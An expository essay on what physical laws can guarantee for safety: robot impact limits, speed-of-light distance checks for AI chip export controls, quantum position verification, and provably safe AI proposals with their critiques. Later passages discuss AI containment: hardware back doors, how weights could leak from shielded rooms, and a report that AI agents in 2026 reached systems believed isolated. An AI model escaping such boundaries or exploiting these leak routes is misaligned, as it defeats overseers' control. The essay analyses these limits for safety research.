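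Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how a limit on force becomes a limit on speed. The standard treats body tissue as a spring of stiffness k. If the tissue can tolerate a force F, it can absorb energy F²/2k. When a robot of effective mass m_R hits a body part of effective mass m_H that is free to move, the energy that goes into the tissue is at most ½μv², where v is the speed of impact and

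μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H).

The speed must therefore satisfy

v ≤ F/√(μk).

For the face, the standard allows 65 newtons and assumes a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so the tissue may absorb at most about 0.03 joules. With 4.4 kilograms for the head and 5.5 for a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, the speed limit is about 0.15 metres per second. If the head is against a wall and can't move, all of the arm's kinetic energy can go into the tissue, and the limit falls to about 0.10 metres per second. The 2026 review finds that the standard's own method doesn't fully account for this and may underestimate the danger to a trapped person.

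Limiting a robot's energy before contact is safer than relying on it to stop after it hits someone, because a robot that arrives with little energy doesn't need to react quickly. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that robots that stop when they detect a collision react too slowly to reduce the first spike in force by much.

These limits also show how much slower a robot must move when its controller has to allow for the worst case. The Panda's average limit is about 1.5 metres per second if its controller has data on how the arm's mass is distributed and confirmation that only the chest is at risk and the person can move freely. If the controller has none of this information and must protect a trapped face, the limit is 0.10 metres per second, about fifteen times slower.

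But energy is an imperfect measure of harm. The pain thresholds come mainly from tests on 100 healthy adults, and other people may be more sensitive. The object's shape also matters. Zanella and colleagues point out that the same energy can cause sharp pain from a needle and little or none from a foam ball. Partly for this reason, the 2025 standard no longer classifies a robot by itself as suitable for working alongside people. Engineers have to assess the whole application, including any tool the robot holds.

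### The trigger problem

All these limits cover only the energy that the machine itself delivers, but a machine can also do harm by releasing energy stored somewhere else. Pressing a light switch takes about a hundredth of a joule, less than a robot may deliver to someone's face. If the switch controls a two-kilowatt heater, the heater releases 7.2 million joules in an hour. A spark of less than a thousandth of a joule can ignite petrol vapour, and a litre of petrol releases more than 30 million joules when it burns. The drone's 360 kilojoules don't limit the damage it can do by dropping a lit match in a dry forest.

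None of this violates energy conservation. The energy comes from the power station, the petrol or the trees, which were outside the boundary that the engineer drew. The engineer can move the boundary outward to include them, and the bound becomes

energy released ≤ energy in the machine + energy stored within its reach + energy that enters.

This limit might be useful in an empty concrete room, but in a house with a gas supply the second term is very large, and so is the third unless someone shuts off the gas.

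An energy limit can help keep a machine away from such stores. Suppose that opening a valve takes 50 joules of work, and the machine has only 5 joules and no way to get more. It can't force the valve open, even with a lever, because a lever increases force but not energy. (A lever could get around a limit on force alone.) But the valve might have a catch that releases with a light touch, or an electric motor that responds to a radio signal. Someone has to examine the valve in detail to rule these out. So a guarantee against harm still requires a model of the machine's surroundings, even though the bound removes the need to model the machine itself.

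This is especially difficult for computers, because sending a message takes very little energy and the message can start machines anywhere. An energy limit low enough to block every message would also stop the computer from reporting its results. Any higher limit would treat harmless and dangerous messages alike if they took the same energy to send.

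## Can the speed of light prove where a device is, or that two devices have not communicated?

Relativity limits how soon a harmful message can arrive, although an energy limit can't stop a computer from sending one. No information can travel faster than c, the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Like energy conservation, this limit applies whatever the equipment is made of and whoever built it. In security, a quick enough reply shows that a device is nearby, and two devices that are far enough apart are briefly unable to exchange messages.

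### Distance bounding

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, give the example of a person who proves their identity to a computer at the entrance to a building. The computer needs to know that the person is really at the door, and that nobody is relaying the messages from somewhere else. It can send an unpredictable question and time the answer. An answer that left before the question arrived could be correct only by luck. If the responder is at distance d, the question and the answer each take at least d/c, so the total time t is at least 2d/c. Therefore

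d ≤ ct/2.

If a correct answer arrives within one millisecond, the responder is at most 150 kilometres away. An answer has to arrive within 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to show that someone is within 10 metres of a door.

Ordinary cryptography takes much longer than that, so Brands and Chaum timed the exchange of single bits. In their basic protocol, the responder first chooses secret bits and commits to them, which is like handing them over in a sealed envelope. Each question is a 0 or a 1, and the responder answers by reporting whether that bit differs from its next secret bit. After the timed part, the responder opens the envelope and signs a record of the exchange with its secret key. An impostor who guesses has an even chance of getting each answer right, and about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all the answers right over 20 rounds.

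Real devices need some time to respond. If a device at distance d takes an extra time τ, the limit that the verifier calculates is

ct/2 = d + cτ/2,

so each microsecond of processing makes the device look up to 150 metres farther away. Glass fibre has a similar effect because light travels through it at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the figure that the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses. A device at the end of 100 kilometres of fibre can't answer in less than one millisecond, and the verifier can then conclude only that it is within 150 kilometres.

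A slow processor, a busy network or a roundabout route can make a device look farther away than it is, but never nearer. So the verifier doesn't need a model of the network, and a dishonest responder gains nothing by adding delay.

A distance limit holds regardless of the responder's equipment only if the verifier calculates it with c, the speed of light in a vacuum. Subtracting expected delays gives a tighter limit, but one that depends on that equipment. For example, a verifier who assumes that every signal travels through fibre would conclude from an answer within one millisecond that the device is within 100 kilometres. But someone with a radio link, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum, could give the same answer from almost 150 kilometres away. Systems that time ultrasound have a much worse version of this problem, since radio waves are about a million times faster than sound.

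### What a correct answer proves

The timing shows that something within range had the secret needed to answer. Brands and Chaum's door computer can't distinguish an identity card from a perfect copy of it. In their simplest protocol, a distant cardholder could even give an accomplice the list of secret bits without revealing the key. The owner of a smuggled device might have a reason to do this, although a bank customer has none.

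To conclude that a particular device is within range, the verifier must also assume that the device's key has never left it. This hedged premise depends on how well the manufacturer has protected the key, not on relativity. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to an AI chip might extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips. The method still needs to be tested on many more chips and against people trying to imitate a chip.

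### Location checks for AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers still took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes using signal delays to check where such chips are. It finds that this looks fairly cheap and feasible with software alone. The method would be much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to deceive.

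In such a check, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its key and returns it. If the server is in Singapore, almost 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese coast, a correct answer within 13 milliseconds shows that the key is not in China, even if most of that time went on processing and network delays. A server in Hanoi is less useful. The Chinese border is less than 150 kilometres away, so even an answer within one millisecond doesn't rule out China.

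Servers have to be close to the chips because real networks are slow. In the forum post's example, an answer within 6 milliseconds would show that the chip is within 900 kilometres of the server. But if the connection takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times as long as plain fibre, the server has to be within 100 kilometres of the chip for the answer to arrive in time. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that the scheme would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

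Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared delay checks with other ways of locating chips, including satellite positioning. They judged that only delay checks and physical inspections are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. Feldgoise says, however, that delay checks have serious limitations and that inspections would be a useful supplement.

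A chip with no network connection can't respond, and a missing response doesn't show where the chip is, since it may be in a smuggler's warehouse or in a data centre with a broken cable. Regulators would have to decide how to handle these chips, perhaps by sending an inspector. A correct response also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that tracking isn't feasible at scale. That seems too strong as a claim about locating chips, but the example is a good reason not to treat a chip's location as evidence of what it is doing.

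The Chip Security Act would make location checks a requirement under US law. The version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 required exporters to equip advanced AI chips with security mechanisms and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. By November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies could comply through inspections, signed statements or delay checks. Of these, only delay checks use the speed of light. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

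The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says the representatives never put it in writing.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, and the Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last committee chairman whose agreement was needed had accepted it as part of the final defence package. Congress still had to pass that package, as it has every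 year for half a century.

NVIDIA introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use it. NVIDIA said that customers could use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and that it covered more than 100,000 chips. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which relays a Reuters report, the software estimates which country a chip is in from network delays and from data that the chip signs.

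NVIDIA's announcement gives no error rate for these estimates, and its technical description doesn't discuss location accuracy. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations in an audit, or when the requirement will start. If a server times answers that only the chip's key could produce, the limit ct/2 applies even to a dishonest owner, but if the software compares delays with what is typical for each country, an unusual network could lead to a wrong location. According to the technical description, only the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can prove their identity to the service, which excludes the older Hopper chips.

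### Proving a position without a key

Since keys can leak, cryptographers have asked whether a device could prove where it is without one, using its position as its only credential. In 2009 Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky proved that it can't if the messages are non-quantum. Whatever questions the verifiers ask, several cooperating parties can give the right answers at the right times even though none of them is at the claimed position. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010), by Harry Buhrman and colleagues, stresses that the theorem holds even if the cheaters can't solve hard mathematical problems.

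The theorem is consistent with the ct/2 bound. Each verifier can still be sure that somebody within range answered, but the verifiers can't tell whether the same party answered them all. Chandran and colleagues showed that a secure protocol is possible if the cheaters can store only a limited amount of information. Buhrman and colleagues regard that assumption as hard to justify in practice.

The proof relies on the cheaters copying the verifiers' messages, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Adrian Kent and others had therefore studied quantum protocols since 2002. Buhrman and colleagues proved that cheaters can defeat every quantum protocol too if they share enough entanglement, the quantum link that lets measurements on separate particles give related results. Some protocols are secure against cheaters who share no entanglement.

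Cheating may require far more entanglement than anyone could have. The method in Buhrman and colleagues' proof needs an amount that grows doubly exponentially, and *The Garden-Hose Model* (2011) reports that Salman Beigi and Robert König reduced this to a single exponential in the length of the messages. For scale, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ pairs of entangled particles. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) concludes that these general methods are impractical. But a particular protocol may be breakable with much less entanglement, and nobody has proved that cheating must always take this much.

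Experiments have begun to test the theory. *Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (2025) reports first results with single photons. It identifies the slowness of light in fibre as a loophole, because cheaters could send signals faster through the air. In *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026), two verifiers stood on opposite sides of the device, each about 980 metres from it. They used weak laser pulses, and each of the five trials succeeded after 10 million rounds. The device took at most 247.8 nanoseconds to respond. That delay makes it look up to 37 metres too far from each verifier, so the two limits together confine it to a stretch of 74.3 metres.

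In *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further by removing the need to trust the quantum equipment. They used two verifiers 195 metres apart, one of which measured a particle entangled with another held by the device they were checking. If the results agree strongly enough, a quantum measurement must have taken place inside the target region. They set the protocol so that cheaters outside the region would pass less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts. The region's volume was 4.53 times smaller than an ordinary protocol with the same delays could guarantee.

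This result still assumes that the verifiers can trust their own clocks and records, and that cheaters share almost no entanglement before each trial. Kavuri and colleagues prove that longer questions would protect against cheaters who share more entanglement. *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (2026) addresses one of the practical obstacles, the loss of photons in city-sized networks. None of these experiments has yet located a device across the hundreds of kilometres that export controls would require.

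### Isolation by distance

The same limit can show that two devices have not communicated. If two events happen a distance L apart and within a time L/c of each other, neither can have influenced the other, whatever walls or wiring lie between them. But for two rooms 10 metres apart, this time is only 33 nanoseconds, or about 100 clock cycles of a typical processor.

Physicists used this kind of isolation in 2015 to test whether particles carry instructions that fix the results of measurements in advance. Suppose that each of two stations receives one of two questions and answers +1 or −1. Let A and A′ be the first station's answers to its two questions, and B and B′ the second station's. If neither station's answer depends on the other's question, then

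AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

One of the brackets is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the average of this quantity over many trials can't exceed 2. John Clauser and three colleagues derived this version of John Bell's theorem in 1969. In quantum theory, the average can reach about 2.83 for entangled particles.

Two stations that could exchange messages would easily exceed 2 without any quantum effects, so the experiment has to rule out communication. Bas Hensen, Ronald Hanson and colleagues at Delft University of Technology placed their stations 1.3 kilometres apart, a distance light takes about 4.3 microseconds to cross. Within that time, a random number generator chose each station's question and the station recorded its answer. Over 245 trials the average was 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. If the true limit were 2, the chance of a result this high would be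 at most 4 per cent. Teams in Boulder and Vienna soon obtained much stronger statistical evidence with photons.

In these experiments, the distance between the two stations blocks only new information from passing between them in time. They can still share a strategy set up beforehand. If the questions were also predictable, the stations' answers could be coordinated as if they had communicated. The argument therefore assumes that the random choices are made fresh within the 4.3 microseconds.

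Cryptographers can use the same short window to question people. In a zero-knowledge proof, someone shows that they know a secret without revealing it. In 2021, Pouriya Alikhani and colleagues demonstrated a version that relies on relativity. The secret is a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Such a colouring can be extremely hard to find for a large network. Two provers who share the secret stand apart, each next to a verifier. For every round, they shuffle the colours and number them 0, 1 and 2, then randomly split each point's number into two numbers that add up to it, ignoring multiples of three.

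Sometimes the verifiers ask both provers about the same line. One prover gives the first part of the colour at each end, and the other gives the second part. Adding the parts reveals the two colours, which must differ. At other times the verifiers ask both provers for the same part of the same point's colour, and the answers must match. Provers who had no valid colouring could pass if each knew what the other had been asked. But they must answer before that information could reach them, so they will eventually fail a check. An honest pair reveals nothing useful, because the colours change every round. Alikhani and colleagues ran the protocol over 60 metres, which allows 200 nanoseconds per round, and over 400 metres. Each proof took about a second.

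Distance can't isolate devices for much longer than this. To prevent two computers from communicating for one second, they must be 300,000 kilometres apart, more than three-quarters of the way to the Moon. Isolating them for a day requires about 26 billion kilometres, roughly as far as the spacecraft Voyager 1 has travelled since 1977.

Anyone who needs longer isolation has to rely on walls, filters and unplugged cables. A metal room can weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion, so a one-watt transmitter inside sends out a ten-billionth of a watt. Suppose a receiver outside picks up a millionth of that. If the only noise is thermal noise at room temperature, the receiver needs at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit, the same as Landauer's limit. It could then receive up to 35,000 bits, or a couple of pages of text, every second.

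The room therefore limits how fast information can leave but does not stop it. The limit also depends on how strong the transmitter is, how well the door seals, and whether the walls block sound, heat and changes in the power supply as well as radio. Like the energy limits, this limit needs a boundary premise, but with many more channels to check. Relativity removes the need for this premise, but only for a few nanoseconds or microseconds at a time.

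### How well tested is the limit?

The speed limit is closely tied to Lorentz invariance, the symmetry behind special relativity's version of the principle of relativity. Suppose that a signal covers a distance Δx in a time Δt. An observer moving in the same direction at speed v measures a time proportional to

Δt − vΔx/c².

If a signal travels at twice the speed of light, an observer moving in the same direction at more than half the speed of light finds that it arrived before it left. If everyone could send such signals, two people moving apart could make a reply arrive before the question was sent. Physicists therefore conclude from Lorentz invariance, and the assumption that nobody can send messages into the past, that nothing carries a message faster than light.

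Experiments have tested the symmetry precisely. In 2015 Moritz Nagel and colleagues compared the speed of light in different directions, using two cooled sapphire resonators on a turntable, and found no difference at a level of about one part in 10¹⁸. In 2017 gravitational waves and gamma rays from two colliding neutron stars reached Earth 1.7 seconds apart after travelling for about 130 million years. The speeds of the two signals therefore differ by at most a few parts in 10¹⁵, even allowing for a possible delay between their emissions. A difference of that size would change a distance limit of 150 kilometres by less than a millionth of a millimetre.

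Some theories of quantum gravity predict that the speed of light depends slightly on its energy E. For example, the speed might be c(1 − E/M), where M is a large energy. In 2024 the LHAASO observatory in China used a bright gamma-ray burst to show that M must be more than ten times the Planck energy if the dependence has this form. Light of a trillion electronvolts would then travel at a speed within one part in 10¹⁷ of c, and radio waves would differ from c by far less.

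Neutrinos give an even stricter limit on faster-than-light travel. A faster-than-light neutrino could lose energy by creating electrons and positrons. In 2025 the KM3NeT collaboration, which runs detectors on the floor of the Mediterranean, reported a neutrino of about 220 million billion electronvolts. To have kept that much energy, it can't have exceeded c by more than about two parts in 10²². This inference assumes that energy and momentum are conserved, so it isn't an independent test of those laws.

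These tests cover only light, gravitational waves and neutrinos, not every possible carrier of messages. A new carrier would have to interact with ordinary matter strongly enough for someone to build a transmitter. Carroll argues that no undiscovered force can noticeably affect everyday objects, which makes such a carrier unlikely, but his argument assumes quantum field theory, which has the speed limit built in.

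The best-known apparent violation of the light-speed limit came from faulty equipment. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres through the Earth from CERN to Gran Sasso had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team later traced the result mainly to a loose fibre-optic connection in its timing system, and further measurements agreed with the speed of light. A verifier with the same fault could place a device 9 metres nearer than it was.

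## Can proofs based on physics guarantee anything important about advanced AI?

A speed limit on a robot arm or a distance limit on a chip guarantees one narrow fact. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want guarantees that would hold against an AI far more intelligent than any person, for example that it will never escape or invent bioweapons. Their starting point is that no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

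### Hardware that runs only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. Such a program comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy a stated specification. An untrusted AI can write both the program and the proof, because the user has to trust only a separate program that checks proofs. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but checking one is easy. They cite a checker of about 300 lines that can handle any proof in ordinary mathematics.

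The programs would run on "provably compliant hardware", which meets a formal specification of its own. Examples are an AI chip that runs only programs with valid proofs and a DNA synthesiser that works only after it receives a proof of safety. If such devices were compulsory everywhere, a terrorist group that wanted to release a virus would fail at every stage. The chips wouldn't run an uncertified AI, the synthesiser wouldn't make the DNA and the drones wouldn't take off.

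Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. Kurt Gödel proved in his completeness theorem that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This inference holds for a completely described machine with finitely many states, since one could in principle check every state it can reach. It doesn't hold if the axioms leave something out. For example, if the axioms describe a lock but don't mention whether anyone has a spare key, nobody can prove that the door will stay shut, even if there is no spare key.

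### Is such hardware like a law of physics?

Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantees of this hardware to immutable laws of physics. They write that the hardware could no more run a forbidden program than our universe could operate a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is fair for a program that can't alter the chip it runs on.

A law of physics such as energy conservation applies equally to machines built badly, in secret or before there were any standards. But the rule that a chip runs only proven code is a hedged law, like the rule that a lift's brake will hold, because it applies only to chips that were built correctly and only while they stay that way.

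Attackers have already exploited such hedges. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row can disturb the charges in the next row and change the bits there, although in the digital model reading changes nothing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that physical attacks on hardware have defeated some formally verified systems. Tegmark and Omohundro describe another attack, in which someone hides an extra capacitor in a chip and a rare instruction gradually charges it until it opens a back door. Checking the chip's official design would not reveal the capacitor, because it isn't in the design. Both attacks obey conservation of charge, so that law doesn't rule them out.

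One could reply that a chip with a hidden capacitor was never provably compliant hardware. That defends the rule the way the runner in Lange's example defends his four-minute mile, and the buyer still needs to know whether the chip on the desk matches the design.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem and list tamper detection as an unsolved challenge. They suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, with circuits that erase the chip's secret keys if anything looks wrong. Physics helps here because, if Carroll is right that no unknown force matters at this scale, an intruder can reach the chip only through a short list of known influences. But every sensor misses signals below some threshold, and a capacitor added at the factory would already be in place when the sensors were switched on. Erasing keys also gives vandals an easy way to disable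 the chip.

A device can also meet its specification without providing much protection. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a claim that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. If so, even a correct proof that nobody could launch the missiles without the code would have offered little protection, because the code was easy to guess.

### World model, specification and verifier

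Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a more general framework called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its environment. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier checks each output before it takes effect. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach.

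The world model can be a whole set of models, M, and the guarantee then has the form

for every model m in M, the AI satisfies the specification in m.

Nobody can predict people's behaviour exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling a range of possible behaviour. A model of a street, for example, might allow for pedestrians walking in any direction at up to three metres per second. Allowing for a wider range of behaviour makes the guarantee more robust, but fewer specifications can then be proved.

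Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. The lowest level has no explicit model. Learned simulators come next, then models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 consists of models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics, which means they may leave out detail but never exclude anything the laws allow. At level 5, the specification must hold in every possible world. The researchers admit that producing level 4 models would take an immense amount of computation.

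They also give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of 92 per cent for a day, but only about 7 per cent for a month. The true probability could be much higher, but the proof doesn't show that. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup system that takes over if the two don't match.

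### Where a conservation law could enter

A conservation law could define a level between 4 and 5. M would contain every world in which energy obeys the balance equation and no more than a stated power crosses the boundary. The proof about robots with energy tanks already has this form, because it covers every passive object that the arm might touch. An engineer could treat other poorly understood parts of a system in the same way. For example, a model of a warehouse could let a damaged battery release its 100 kilojoules in any way, so nobody would have to predict how it burns.

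This would make many physical models sounder, but most specifications also depend on facts that conservation laws don't determine. The drug penicillamine comes in two mirror-image forms. They contain the same atoms and have the same energy, apart from a minuscule effect of the weak force, but one is a medicine and the other is toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics wouldn't be enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn by observation.

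*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes AI researcher Ben Goertzel's different worry that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would require the system to stay within the range where today's theories are known to be accurate. That seems a good answer for energy conservation, since general relativity changed the law fundamentally but had a negligible effect on its predictions for a one-metre box. It is less reassuring if an AI could discover physics that people don't know. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, accepts this limit in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and restricts the proposal to systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

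### Does the framework only move the problem?

Andrew Dickson, whose 2024 critique Ammann answers at length, objects that any such proof would apply to a simplified and uncertain model, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but the guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson also thinks useful proofs would require impossibly detailed measurements of the world's starting state. He therefore doesn't expect provably safe DNA synthesisers, drones that provably never hurt anyone or chatbots that provably never misinform.

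Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the framework has only "moved" the problem "around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value, and nobody has to measure every detail of the starting state. The model only has to be sound, meaning that whatever it rules out can't happen. She also says that the approach doesn't promise complete safety, but a proof that a failure has at most a 1 per cent chance of happening would still be valuable. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in this one they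 are at least explicit.

This answers the demand for perfect measurements but not Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because someone still has to show that the limit is sound. A limit of 50 degrees is sound only if nothing missing from the model could supply more heat. Ammann's own example shows how hard this is to establish. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot played well, but, as she notes, nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. Energy conservation can provide a sound limit in a case like this. Whatever the rubber does, the ball can't leave with more energy than the ball and bat already had plus what the arm supplies.

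Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI trying to cause harm can improvise and needs only one plan to work, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan.

The two sides also disagree about what the proposals were. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark had a much simpler check in mind, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the synthesiser would provably make nothing else. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Dickson's critics are right that these specifications are much narrower than the ones he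 attacks, but the proposals include broader ones too. Tegmark and Omohundro ask for designs that are "provably safe for humans", and Dalrymple and colleagues give as one example an AI that judges any given sequence using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

Ammann's proposal falls in between. A virus has to get into a human cell to infect it, so a model could compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the cell's surface and reject the virus if any pairing might let it in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts. However, only infection of a human counts as harm under this test, so a gene for a poison or a virus that destroys wheat would pass.

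Hatfield-Dodds adds that the neural networks in modern AI are far too large for existing verification tools, and that ordinary software can't match them at the tasks they do best. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that the networks are too messy to verify. They hope other AI systems will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They expect no loss of performance, because they think a network's advantage lies in learning an algorithm rather than running it. This may work, but it depends on extraction tools that they list as future work. Checking a network's outputs instead, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, avoids this difficulty but makes the guarantee depend even more on the world model.

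### Limits outside the software

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) suggests relying less on specifications and more on hardware that limits an AI's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. He models this on the circuit breaker, which responds to the current regardless of which program draws it.

Young gives two theoretical reasons for doubting that software rules can be enough. One is a proof about an AI's task of checking its own understanding of its instructions. It shows that a simplified version of this task is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This result concerns the hardest cases, so many others may still be manageable. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that engineers routinely use automatic solvers to check chip designs, and the logical problems those solvers handle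 are also NP-complete.

The other reason is an inequality from information theory,

I(O; I) < H(O).

Here O is the truth about whether something is harmful, H(O) is the uncertainty about it, and I(O; I) is the amount of that uncertainty that the specification I removes. Young says that the inequality holds whenever there is any initial uncertainty, but the strict inequality also requires the premise that no specification fully captures harm. Without that premise the two sides can be equal, as when a perfect record of a coin toss removes all uncertainty about the result. Young defends the premise by appealing to philosophical work on meaning. It is plausible, and Dalrymple and colleagues also call harm a vague concept, but the theorem assumes it.

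Young's practical proposal doesn't depend on either result. It is a short account of work in progress on AI systems with bodies, and it reports no devices or experiments. A circuit breaker has an advantage over a rule in software, since no program can rewrite it. But it is still a manufactured object, which can stick. Young writes that such limits can't be "convinced" or "tricked". That is true of the breaker itself, but an electrician could be convinced or tricked into replacing it with a larger one.

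### What each guarantee would rest on

How much physics can contribute depends on what people want to guarantee. The table separates the premises for three properties.

| Property | Premises from physics | Premises from engineering | Premises that define harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre never exceeds a set amount of computing | Energy conservation and Landauer's limit | The power limit works, there is no other supply, and the chips are no more efficient than assumed | None, though someone has to choose the amount |
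| An AI never leaves a building | Objects and signals must cross the walls to get out | The walls, filters and guards cover every way out | None, though someone has to decide what counts as the AI |
| An AI causes no serious harm | A limit on the energy that the AI's own equipment can release | A sound model of everything the AI can affect, including people | A definition of serious harm, and of what it means to cause it |

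### A cap on computing

Suppose a breaker limits a data centre to one megawatt. If its chips are as efficient as Nvidia's B200, they can perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would need about 17 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that some AI laws use. If we assume only Landauer's limit instead of a particular chip, one megawatt could be enough for 10²⁶ operations in less than half a minute, and a reversible computer could need even less energy. The strength of the cap therefore comes almost entirely from knowing which chips are in the building, which is a fairly safe premise because inspectors can check.

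Tegmark and Omohundro describe a finer control, which they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A chip would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running, so whoever issues the tokens could slow it down or stop it. Unlike a breaker, this could stop one project and leave others running, but it relies on the chip's own circuits working as designed. Neither method limits copies of the AI that run elsewhere. Computations below a cap could also still be harmful, especially as better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations.

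### Confinement to a place

Physics is more useful for keeping a chip in a building. A chip can't vanish from a locked room and reappear outside, because the charge in any region can change only by crossing the region's boundary, and at this scale the same is true of baryon number. The chip has to go through a door or a wall, where someone can check for it.

A trained AI is a file, though, and copying a file leaves the original where it was. No balance equation applies to the number of copies, so nobody can detect a theft by checking that the file is still there. Energy limits don't help either. At the thermal noise limit, a receiver would need only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules to receive a one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits), less than a tenth of the kinetic energy of a flying mosquito.

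A limit on the rate is more useful. If the shielded room in the previous section leaked 35,000 bits a second, the file would take about seven years to get out. But someone could carry the file past the shielding on a memory card that weighs less than a gram, and a short message could leak out in a fraction of a second. In 2026, AI agents reached computer systems outside tests that their developers believed to be isolated, because the boundaries failed without any law of physics being broken.

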